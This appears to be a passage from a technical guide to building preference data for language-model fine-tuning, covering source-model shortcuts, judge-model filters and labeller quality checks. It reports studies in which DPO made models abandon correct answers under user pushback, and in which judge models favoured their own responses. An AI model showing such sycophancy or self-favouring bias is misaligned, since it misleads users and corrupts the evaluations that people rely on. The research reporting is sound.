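The Allen Institute for AI used this method for the reasoning version of its open model Olmo 3, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that too few open reasoning models were available to build a varied pool. The developers filtered only the chosen responses, because mistakes in the rejected ones may provide a useful contrast. For the non-reasoning version, they combined such pairs with pairs ranked by a judge model and found that each kind added some benefit.

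### Style as a shortcut

When one model writes every chosen response, a policy can learn to recognise that model's style instead of quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature, such as bullet points, predicts the label. If the feature appears in a share p_c of chosen responses and p_r of rejected ones, and the two models write independently, then always guessing the response with the feature, and tossing a coin when both or neither have it, is correct with probability

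accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, a guess based only on bullet points is right 75% of the time, however large the dataset. An overall figure can hide the problem. For example, the stronger model might use headings 60 percentage points more often than the weaker one in maths and 60 points less often in coding. With equal numbers of maths and coding prompts, the overall difference is zero, but headings predict the label with 80% accuracy within each subject.

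Curci and colleagues rebuilt a preference dataset for a small OLMo 2 model, each time taking responses from only one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data, in which a judge ranked responses from many models, raised the OLMo model's average score on four tests by 4.8 points. Training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. In some of these versions, length was an obvious shortcut for telling the preferred response from the rejected one.

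| Source of the pairs | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 |

The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference but still gave poor results, so Curci and colleagues looked at formatting. They trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses to maths problems using only formatting features such as bold text and hash marks. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another.

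Drawing responses from more models weakens such shortcuts, because a model that uses a feature more often sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. With nine models and no judge, three of four policies improved on the single-pair average, but all four remained well below the results with the original data. Adding models also can't remove a shortcut based on a feature that better models share, such as longer answers.

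These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who also trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on responses from a single pair of Qwen models. Its average rose from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly above the 54.8 it reached with the original data. The studies used different response models, policies and tests, and neither isolates the cause of the difference. A developer would have to compare single-pair and mixed data on their own policy.

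A fixed pair of source models can also pass on behaviour that no individual response shows. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Training only on the response pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B gave 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses gave 0.6%. The larger Qwen model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Across 15 pairs of source models, the logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained policies' rates. Only 11 of the dataset's roughly 260,000 response pairs had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in, so testing the source models would have revealed the problem but reading the response pairs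 would not.

### The policy's own responses

On-policy responses reduce the style shortcut. If the policy writes both responses at the same temperature, every feature is equally likely to appear in either one before anyone chooses, so p_c and p_r can differ only because of the choice. On-policy responses also contain the mistakes the policy makes. Teaching it to avoid another model's mistakes is less useful if it would rarely have made them.

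Responses sampled only from the policy may not include a good one. If the policy solves a maths problem in 2% of attempts, four samples include a correct solution only 8% of the time. In the other 92% of cases, labellers can only choose between wrong answers. A stronger model can supply a correct solution, and using many models, as HelpSteer3 did with 17, adds variety in approach and style.

Developers can take chosen responses from a strong source and some rejected ones from the policy. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% on-policy rejected responses, the AlpacaEval2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen responses and from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. A share of 20% did no better. With good chosen responses, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Pan and colleagues did not try higher shares because other researchers had reported unstable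 training.

If every rejected response comes from the current policy, the result of training depends mostly on the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues prove that, for small β, DPO then comes close to imitating them. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval2, and imitation scored 35.8. Such pairs also bring back the style shortcut, since the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources.

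### Offering a real choice of values

Several responses from one model can differ in wording but express the same values. Someone who asks for help after a bereavement might want comfort that draws on their faith or secular advice. If all the responses are secular, the label can't record a preference for a religious one.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how common this problem is. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each: two that expressed opposing values, one that was balanced, and Llama 3.3-70B's default response. The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from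 survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, but English responses from 21 language models fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression sides, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

Drawing more samples is an inefficient remedy. Sets of four independent samples at a temperature of 1 contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time. If every sample has the same chance of being traditional, that chance is about 4%, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. Reaching 60% would then take 23 samples per prompt, and more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional response.

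Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether models could learn each set of values from such data. They had a judge model choose which response to a PRISM prompt was closer to a given value, and trained Llama models on those choices. With independent samples, even from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on that value only about as often as expected by chance. With negatively correlated samples from one model, they won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. Because the same judge labeled the data and graded the trained models, the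 experiment shows that the value could be learned from the data but doesn't show whether people would prefer the trained models.

The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labellers in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, labellers chose among three deliberately different responses and one default Llama response. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how preferences vary on the same question. The median labeller completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. Labellers explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

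Deliberately different responses are less suitable for other purposes. A model that must produce four contrasting answers may write some that it would never give in normal use, and if the question is factual, it may add a wrong answer to create contrast.

### Measuring the responses

Similarity within pairs is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two responses. A low score doesn't guarantee a real choice, since differently worded responses can express the same values. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not steadily widen the range of values. A more direct measure is to classify the responses with a judge model and compute the share of candidate sets that have at least one response at each end of a chosen dimension.

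The useful figures for length are the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer and the median difference in length, both calculated for each topic. A share somewhat above 50% can be legitimate because fuller answers are sometimes better. If the share is above 80%, as in the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs, a policy can predict most labels from length alone.

The share of wins per source model shows how far a response's origin predicts its label. In this invented example, three models meet in 100 pairs each:

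| Pairing | Wins for the first model | Wins for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70 | 30 |
| A against C | 90 | 10 |
| B against C | 80 | 20 |

Model A wins 80% of its comparisons, B 55% and C 15%. Always guessing the usual winner of each pairing would be right for 240 of 300 labels, or 80%. With a single fixed pair of models, the guess would be right for 100% of labels. High accuracy may reflect only real differences in quality, but it becomes a problem when the models are also easy to tell apart by style. A classifier like the one Curci and colleagues used can test whether they are, as long as responses to the same prompt never appear in both its training and test data.

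## Filtering pairs before people label them

Human labels are expensive, so developers try to remove unhelpful pairs before people label them. A typical filter starts with rule checks that need little compute, then has a judge model or reward model score each response, and finally applies a rule to the two scores to decide whether to keep the pair.

### Rule checks

Software can detect empty responses, responses cut off at the length limit, and pairs whose texts are identical apart from spaces and capitals. Dropping cut-off responses mostly removes long ones, such as programs and stories, so it is often better to regenerate them with a higher limit. Two solutions to a maths problem can share a final answer but differ in how well they explain it, so the check for identical responses has to compare the whole text.

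A classifier can flag unsafe responses. Dropping every flagged pair would also remove pairs that contrast a harmful answer with a good refusal, and those pairs help teach the policy to refuse. A developer can instead send them to labellers who have agreed to read such material.

### A rule for two scores

Hu and colleagues prompt GPT-4 with examples and have it score each response separately, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using criteria that depend on the prompt's category. They drop pairs with equal scores because they believe these can't teach a reward model to tell responses apart. They also drop pairs with extreme differences, such as 5 against 1, because they expect the reward model to rank these correctly already.

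If GPT-4 used all five scores equally often and independently, 20% of pairs would have equal scores and 8% would score 5 against 1. The filter removed nearly 60%, so the scores probably clustered on a few values, or some smaller differences also counted as extreme. With only five scores, many ties may come from the coarse scale rather than from equally good responses. Hu and colleagues trained reward models only on pairs that had passed the filter, so their results don't show whether the dropped pairs would have helped.

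### How much a pair can teach

The Bradley-Terry model offers a way to test both reasons for dropping pairs. The last layer of a reward model computes a score as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the response. Let d be the list of differences between two responses' features and w the list of weights. The probability that the first response wins is then

p = σ(w · d)

Write the label as h = 1 if the first response wins and h = 0 if it loses. The log-probability of the label changes with the weights at a rate of

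(h − p) d

This rate is zero on average, and its variance measures how precisely the label pins down the weights. Statisticians call that variance the Fisher information. Added up over the features, it is

information = p(1 − p) × ‖d‖²

where ‖d‖² is the sum of the squared differences. Liu and colleagues and Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, both use this result to choose pairs for labelling. Shen and colleagues compare an obvious pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

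The table applies the formula to an invented reward model with two features, accuracy and brevity, each with a weight of 1.

| Pair | Difference in accuracy, brevity | Reward gap | p | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical responses | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One is more accurate, the other briefer | 2, −2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| One is more accurate, equally brief | 2, 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
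| One is more accurate and briefer | 2, 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

The calculation supports dropping identical responses and, to a lesser extent, obvious pairs. But the pair that sets accuracy against brevity is the most informative in the table, because its label helps show how people weigh the two. Its responses also have equal scores, so a filter that uses only scores can't distinguish it from a pair of identical responses.

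Two responses can easily have equal scores and very different features, because real reward models have many features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for one built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. With a single feature, equal scores would mean equal features, and Hu and colleagues' rule would be close to ideal. The most informative pair would then be one in which people prefer the better response about 92% of the time.

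Experiments with judge models also suggest that equal scores can hide differences between responses. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two models score responses from 0 to 10 and treated average scores within 0.25 as equal. They then had 20 other models choose between equally scored responses, showing each pair in both orders. They designated one response in each pair in advance. When neither response was its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the designated one in both orders in 42% of trials. If either response was equally likely to be designated, Claude would have picked the other one in both orders about as often, giving it a consistent favourite in about 84% of pairs. Several smaller models rarely had a consistent favourite, and Claude's choices may reflect style more than quality.

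Selecting only close pairs is also inadequate, because any number of pairs like the accuracy-against-brevity one would show the relative size of the two weights but not their combined size. Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on responses from three language models. The best and most stable results came from D-optimal design, which selects pairs that together give precise estimates of all the weights, and from a variant that also takes into account the pairs already labelled. Both did better than choosing the pairs with p closest to 0.5 or those with the largest predicted gaps. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so the test did not cover the mistakes people make when they are tired or confused.

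### When to drop equally scored pairs

Labels are less reliable when the two responses are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the chance that a labeller picks the better response as σ(β × gap), where β is the labeller's ability and the gap is the positive difference in quality between the responses. With β = 1, the chance is 62% for a gap of 0.5 and 95% for a gap of 3. Low reliability alone is not a reason to drop a pair, though. If careful labellers split evenly between an accurate answer and a brief one, the split is useful evidence that they value the two answers about equally.

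The case for dropping close pairs is stronger if labellers stop trying on them. Suppose labellers guess at random on 60% of the pairs that set accuracy against brevity. The information falls from 2.00 to 0.32, a factor of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, which leaves less than the 0.42 from a clearer pair that they judge with care. If they pick the longer response when unsure, the labels also become biased. In Wu's experiment, described above, errors concentrated on the closest pairs removed almost all of the signal.

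If only one in ten equally scored pairs is useful, a developer pays for ten judgements to get one useful label. A developer can raise that share by using embedding similarity to find and drop pairs whose responses are nearly identical, then sending a sample of the rest to careful labellers. Dropping all equally scored pairs would remove many of the comparisons between two good answers that a reward model needs.

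### Errors in the scores

Even strong judge models often give the same response different scores. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 responses, the two models gave identical scores to only 16.7% of them, although 91.4% of their scores were within one point of each other. Whether the two responses in a pair count as equal therefore depends partly on which model scores them.

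Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on about 541,000 comparisons. To measure position bias, they showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table shows six of the judges. MT-Bench contains human preferences, while JudgeBench labels are based on objective correctness.

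| Judge model | Favoured position wins | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2% | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.7% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.2% | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Newer models are not always less biased. GPT-5.4 is an example, though Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have affected the results. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in five languages and found that, on average, they favoured the response shown first in every language. Scoring each response separately, as Hu and colleagues do, avoids this bias. A filter that compares responses needs to show the judge each pair in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, it is safer to treat the pair as a tie than to drop it, because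 dropping all such pairs would remove many close ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people on 85% of the MT-Bench pairs in which the people had a preference, but its kappa was only 0.49. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for such differences, would lower kappa only to about 0.77 if "A", "B" and "tie" were equally common labels. The 85% also leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about which pairs are ties, and a rule that drops pairs with equal scores depends on identifying ties correctly.

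The evidence is mixed on whether model judges favour longer responses. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's choice and the difference in length, with values below 0.011 for all 21 models. *PRIMEAPE* compared judges with people and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more. Two small models favoured them slightly less than people did. The comparison with people is more relevant to a filter, because people sometimes have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions for the judges and warn against applying their result to other instructions.

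A judge can also favour its own responses. To separate this bias from real differences in quality, Yang and colleagues measured how often a model consistently chose its own response over one with an equal score. They compared this with how often it chose a designated response by another model. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own responses 74% of the time and the other models' responses 43% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, with rates of 19% and 42%. Having the judge choose a response on each of five qualities and taking the majority choice reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the models where it was large.

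*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses another check, which compares the rank a model gives its own response with the rank outside judges give it. A model that writes good answers ranks high in both, so it doesn't appear biased. The easiest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the responses.

### How a filter can confirm the judge's bias

A biased filter can distort a dataset even if every human label is correct. Suppose 300 pairs each contain one response by the judge model and one by another model. The judge's response is one point better in 100 pairs, equally good in 100, and one point worse in 100. If the judge scores its own responses one point too high and the filter drops pairs with equal scores, the filter removes the 100 pairs in which the judge's response is worse.

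| True quality of the judge's response | Pairs | Difference in scores | Result | Judge's response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point better | 100 | +2 | Kept | 100 |
| Equal | 100 | +1 | Kept | 50 |
| One point worse | 100 | 0 | Dropped | |

The filter removed every pair in which the judge's response was worse, so labellers choose the judge's response in 150 of the 200 remaining pairs, or 75%. An unbiased judge would have kept those pairs as well as the ones in which its response was better, and the share would have been 50%. A reward model trained on the filtered pairs could learn to favour the judge's style. Filters that run after labelling can have a similar effect if they drop labels that don't match a model's predictions.

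Score rules can also remove whole topics. In maths, for example, a judge might give every correct answer a 5 and every wrong answer a 1. Hu and colleagues' rule would then drop every pair, because two correct answers or two wrong ones would tie, and a correct answer paired with a wrong one would count as extreme. Setting the rule separately for each topic would avoid this.

A developer can choose thresholds by having people label about 100 pairs at each score difference. If people prefer the higher-scored response in only 85% of the pairs scored 5 against 1, those pairs are less obvious than the developer would expect from the scores. If a reward model does the scoring, the developer might keep pairs with score gaps between 0.4 and 3, where the higher-scored response has a predicted 60% to 95% chance of winning. Those probabilities also need checking against human labels.

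### Auditing the filter

Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two kinds of task, showing it pairs in both orders, repeating the test at least three times, and correcting its agreement with people for chance. Consistent verdicts are not enough, because a judge can consistently favour the same position. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdicts on repeated runs but had the largest position bias.

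These tests check the judge, but a developer must also check the filter, most directly by having people label a random sample of the discarded pairs. Mixing these with pairs that passed, and hiding the scores, keeps labellers from guessing which pairs were rejected. The developer also has to define a "good" pair in advance. A definition that requires all labellers to agree would exclude pairs in which two qualities compete, though these can be the most informative.

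If 24 of 300 sampled discarded pairs turn out to be good, the estimated share of good pairs among all the discards is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 12%. This interval is calculated with the Wilson method, which works well for small percentages. Quadrupling the sample size would roughly halve the width of the interval.

When 8% of the pairs a filter discards are good, it can lose more than 8% of all the good pairs. If the 150,000 prompts in Hu and colleagues' project were the pool before screening and each gave one pair, the filter discarded 81,000 pairs and passed 54,000, of which labellers kept 30,000. If 8% of the discards were good, the filter would have lost about 6,500 of 36,500 good pairs, or 18%. Labelling every discard to recover them would take 12.5 judgements per good pair, compared with 1.8 for the pairs that passed. The filter would still save a lot of work,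 and the developer could look for a group of discards that contains most of the lost good pairs.

An overall sample can miss a problem in one topic. If it includes only 20 discarded poetry pairs and none is good, the true share of good pairs could still be as high as 14%. Comparing the data before and after filtering shows which topics need their own sample, as in this invented example:

| Topic | Pairs before | Pairs after | Share kept | Median length difference before | Median length difference after |
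|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 400 | 220 | 55% | 60 words | 110 words |
| Coding | 200 | 110 | 55% | 50 words | 55 words |
| Creative writing | 200 | 50 | 25% | 90 words | 95 words |
| Maths | 200 | 20 | 10% | 40 words | 40 words |

The developer should first sample the discarded maths pairs, because the filter kept only 10% of all maths pairs. In the information pairs, the typical length difference nearly doubled after filtering, which suggests that the judge's scores partly follow length and that the filter dropped many pairs of similar length as ties. The developer can check this by calculating how often the judge scores the longer response higher, and how often labellers prefer it in the same pairs.

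## Recruiting, instructing and checking labellers

Pairs that pass the filter go to labellers. Two careful people may prefer different responses, so developers can't mark most labels right or wrong. They control quality indirectly, through entry requirements, detailed instructions and tests on a small share of the items.

Few companies publish how they recruit, instruct and check labellers. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found little detail on how developers select and train labellers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, give a much fuller account of how NVIDIA collected 40,476 labelled pairs, and print the instructions that labellers received.

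### The HelpSteer3 protocol

The coding and multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by April 2023. The general and STEM prompts came from WildChat. Wang and colleagues sampled ShareGPT by language and WildChat by topic and complexity, so that a few popular uses would not dominate the dataset. Two models from a set of 17 answered each prompt, which keeps the chosen responses from all reflecting one model's style.

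Many prompts were the latest turn in a longer conversation. Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's earlier answers with answers from the 17 models to keep ChatGPT's text out of the data. A user's follow-up can then refer to something the new answer didn't mention, but the team read about a hundred of these conversations and judged the problem rare.

More than 6,400 labellers from 77 countries or regions took part. The data vendor Scale AI supplied labellers for general, STEM and coding prompts, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for prompts in other languages. STEM labellers needed a degree in a relevant subject, coding labellers needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual labellers had to be fluent in the language. Labellers without such knowledge may choose the answer that sounds more confident, and many may make the same mistake.

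The main rules address different errors:

| Rule | Error it can prevent |
|---|---|
| Skip and flag tasks outside one's language or skills | Guessing on items the labeller can't judge |
| Rate each response on five scales before comparing the two | Choosing on a first impression |
| Choose one of six strengths of preference, with no option for a tie | Avoiding hard decisions |
| Choose "neither response is valid" if both are very poor | Naming a winner where none deserves it |
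| Give a reason in 10 to 50 words | Clicking without reading |
| Collect labels from three to five people independently | One person's lapse deciding the label |
| Allow web searches | Preferring a false but plausible claim |
| Forbid language model tools | Recording a chatbot's judgement as a person's |

Labellers first rate each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, then choose one of six preference strengths, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The difference between the two ratings limits their choice. "Slightly better" allows a difference of at most one point, and "much better" requires at least two. Software can therefore flag a label that contradicts the labeller's own ratings.

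The instructions also rank the criteria, with helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity matter only when everything else is equal. Labellers have to weigh errors by importance instead of counting them. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response names the right team but gets the date and city wrong, and the other gets the date and city right but names the wrong team. The first response is better despite having more errors, because the user asked about the winner.

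If two responses seem equally good, labellers should slightly prefer the shorter one. This counters the tendency to pick the longer response when unsure, though it also builds a small preference for brevity into the data. The "neither" option can discard useful data, because a single vote for it removes the pair and, as Lambert points out, a model can learn from a sound comparison of two wrong answers.

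Extra instructions for particular subjects seem to affect what labellers notice. Wang and colleagues asked coding labellers to check whether the code had enough comments, and 38.0% of the reasons for coding pairs contained words about length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general pairs. Labellers' reasons can show what they focused on, whether or not the instructions intended it, but they are weaker evidence that labellers chose carefully, because most people in Wu's experiment, described above, justified a choice they had not made.

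### Earlier practice

The HelpSteer3 protocol is stricter than those of earlier public datasets. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's 2022 helpful-and-harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) used crowdworkers with limited quality controls and took its responses from a few relatively weak models.

For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 labellers in the United States took an English test and a training course that ended with 35 practice responses. They rated each response separately, and at least two people reviewed every rating. HelpSteer3 relies more on independent labels for the same pair of responses. Such labels also show how far people differ, which reviews may hide if reviewers tend to accept the rating in front of them.

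### Three ways to check a labeller

A developer can have an expert label some of the same items, insert questions with known answers, or show a labeller the same item twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare expert review with repetition. In their model, a labeller judges a share η of items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. The chance of agreeing with an expert is

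P(agree) = ½ + ½cη

where c depends on how much careful people agree with one another. If two careful people agree on 75% of items, c is 0.5. A fully careful labeller then agrees with the expert 75% of the time, and one who is careful on 60% of items agrees 65% of the time. The developer can also run the formula backwards. An agreement rate of 65% gives η = (2 × 0.65 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.6.

The formula also covers repeated questions, where c = 1 − δ and δ is the chance that a careful labeller changes their mind. If careful labellers always repeat their answers, c is 1, and the two labellers agree with themselves 100% and 80% of the time. The formula also works for questions with known answers, where c is close to 1 if careful people almost always get them right.

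The table shows how many items each check needs to separate these two labellers, with a 5% chance of failing the fully careful labeller and a 5% chance of passing the other.

| Check | Careful on all items | Careful on 60% | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert label, where careful people agree 75% of the time | 75% | 65% | about 225 |
| Known answer, which careful people get right 98% of the time | 98% | 79% | about 30 |
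| Repeated question, where careful answers repeat 95% of the time | 95% | 77% | about 40 |
| Repeated question, where careful answers always repeat | 100% | 80% | 14 |

The 80% figure assumes that a labeller who reads an item carefully the first time also does so the second time. If labellers instead decide independently each time whether to read carefully, both readings are careful only 36% of the time. Self-agreement is then 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%, and eight repeated questions are enough.

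Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated the least error that any test based on a labeller's answers could achieve. If n is the number of items checked, the chance of passing a careless labeller plus the chance of failing a careful one is at least

½ exp(−nD)

Here D measures how different the two labellers' answers look. On close pairs, D is small because careful people split almost evenly, as coin tosses would. In three of the four preference datasets tested, reducing the error to a reasonable level took between 100 and 500 items per labeller. The fourth, Skywork, had clearer pairs and needed far fewer. These figures are optimistic because they assume the test can use the true preference probabilities. The analysis used reward models' estimates in their place.

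If a labeller completes 1,000 items a week, a weekly review would cover several hundred of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that a company with enough experts for this could have them label the data instead. The released HelpSteer3 pairs came from a large pool of labellers and represent an average of only about 19 to 32 labels per person, too few to test most of them precisely. With such a pool, developers have to rely more on entry requirements and overlapping labels.

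### When repetition fails

Repeating items is cheap because it needs no expert and no agreement between people. But its advantage over expert review depends on δ, and Liu, Wang and colleagues assumed values for δ. In their ideal case, a labeller remembers their own preferences exactly. However, a labeller who remembers a random click can also repeat it and so look careful. Leaving several days and many other items between showings makes this less likely.

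Showing labellers the same pair twice to check their consistency can miss a consistent bias. A labeller who always picks the first response will agree with themselves every time, unless the developer swaps the responses for the second showing. Swapping doesn't help with someone who always picks the longer response. In the mixed-model dataset that Curci and colleagues studied, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs, so this labeller would match only 55% of the dataset's labels despite being perfectly consistent.

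A careful labeller with no settled preference between two similar responses can also fail the check. It is therefore better to repeat pairs with a fairly clear winner and to treat inconsistency on close pairs as information about the pair.

### Choosing golden questions

Questions with known answers are often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give two criteria for choosing them. The answer should be certain, because otherwise an unexpected answer might reflect a legitimate preference. The question should also look like the other questions, because labellers who recognise a test may be careful only on tests. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, since labellers can learn to recognise a smaller set.

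One way to find candidate pairs is to have a reward model predict which response people would prefer in each unlabelled pair, then select the pairs whose predicted probability is furthest from 50%. Experts could then remove unsuitable ones. On most of the six datasets tested, the reward model agreed with the existing labels more than 90% of the time for the 10% of pairs it was most certain about.

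Expert screening is important because a reward model can be certain for a bad reason. If it overrates long responses, the longer response will be the "known" answer to many candidate questions, and labellers who pick responses by length will pass. The method also favours easy questions, which can detect inattention but can't show whether a labeller knows enough to judge a difficult proof.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their questions with 90 people on Prolific, an online research platform. Each person compared nine pairs of responses for safety, and two of the nine were checks. Half the participants received golden questions as their checks, while the other half received the same two questions with an added instruction to pick a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone who passed both checks earned a bonus worth half the base payment.

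| Type of check | Accuracy on other items, passed both checks | Accuracy on other items, failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed questions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated better labellers from worse ones slightly more clearly, but the evidence is weak. With 45 people in each half and seven other items per person, chance could easily produce the 4-point difference between the two gaps. That difference has a standard error of about 5 points even if half the people in each group failed. The experiment also covered only safety comparisons with fairly clear answers.

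### Paying for careful work

Checks can also affect how carefully people work if pay depends on the results. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a company and a labeller who chooses how careful to be. More care takes more effort, and the company sees only the results of n checks. The researchers compare a bonus scheme, which pays a fixed extra sum to anyone who passes at least a set number of checks, with proportional pay, which rises with every check passed.

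In this example, a labeller sees 40 repeated questions and earns a bonus if at least 36 answers match the earlier ones. A careful labeller gives the same answer 95% of the time, as in the third row of the earlier table.

| Share of items judged carefully | Expected matches | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 91% | 67% |
| 60% | 77% | 3% |
| 40% | 68% | 0.1% |

The bonus gives labellers a strong reason to move from 90% to 100%, but almost none to move from 40% to 60%. Proportional pay rewards both improvements at the same rate. A fully careful labeller also misses the bonus 5% of the time, and labellers who dislike risk will want higher pay to make up for that.

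Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how far each rule leaves the company from an ideal in which it can observe care directly. The shortfall shrinks with the number of checks in proportion to

1 / √(I n log n) for a bonus scheme, and 1 / (I n) for proportional pay

It has been proved that no payment rule can reduce the shortfall at a faster rate than proportional pay as the number of checks grows. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall by 75% with proportional pay and by about 56% with a bonus. Bonus schemes improve more slowly because, as the test becomes more precise, labellers can take less care and aim just above the cut-off, so some risk of missing it remains.

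The information in one check is I = c² / (1 − c²η²). For a labeller who is careful on 80% of items (η = 0.8), I is 0.30 for expert review with c = 0.5 and 1.68 for repetition with c = 0.9. One repeated item therefore gives between five and six times as much information as one expert review.

These results come from proofs and simulations, and they describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, not which rule is better with 20 checks. They also assume that labellers dislike risk. If labellers care only about average pay, proportional pay reaches the ideal with any number of checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues also argue that bonuses, by setting a cut-off, give the company clearer control over how much care labellers take.

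A more serious limitation is that the model assumes careless labellers always choose at random. Real labellers who are paid to be consistent could pick the longer response every time and earn full pay with almost no effort. Basing pay on golden questions as well as repeats would make this less profitable, if the shorter response is correct in about half of the golden questions.

### Chatbots, fatigue and vendors

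Labellers who ask a chatbot for the answer are hard to detect, because they can pass all three checks. Norman and colleagues found that language models can agree with people on most pairs that aren't ties and give nearly the same verdicts when asked again. Golden questions chosen by a reward model's certainty are probably also easy for a chatbot. If several labellers use the same chatbot, their errors will match, so collecting three to five labels per pair won't reveal the problem.

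Wang and colleagues report that both HelpSteer3 vendors took measures against chatbot use, but they don't describe the measures or say how often labellers broke the rule. To detect chatbot use, a developer can look for written reasons with near-identical wording, or for long reasons that appear within seconds. The developer can also include golden questions that popular chatbots get wrong and careful people get right. Experts would have to find these by hand, because the reward-model method tends to select questions that chatbots get right.

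Fatigue violates another assumption of the labeller model, that a person has the same η on every item. Suppose a labeller is careful on 90% of items in the first half of a shift and 50% in the second. With the golden questions in the table above, the expected pass rate falls from 93% to 74%, averaging 84% over the shift. A developer who places most golden questions near the start will miss the decline. Developers can compare pass rates by hour to see when labellers need a break, and they can also shorten assignments. When Wang, Dong and colleagues had volunteers rank model responses to 80 prompts, they gave each person only 20 prompts to limit fatigue.

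Evidence on quality problems at data vendors is limited. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have worked on Outlier, a labelling platform, and complained of people trying to cheat the system, but one anonymous post can't show how common cheating is.

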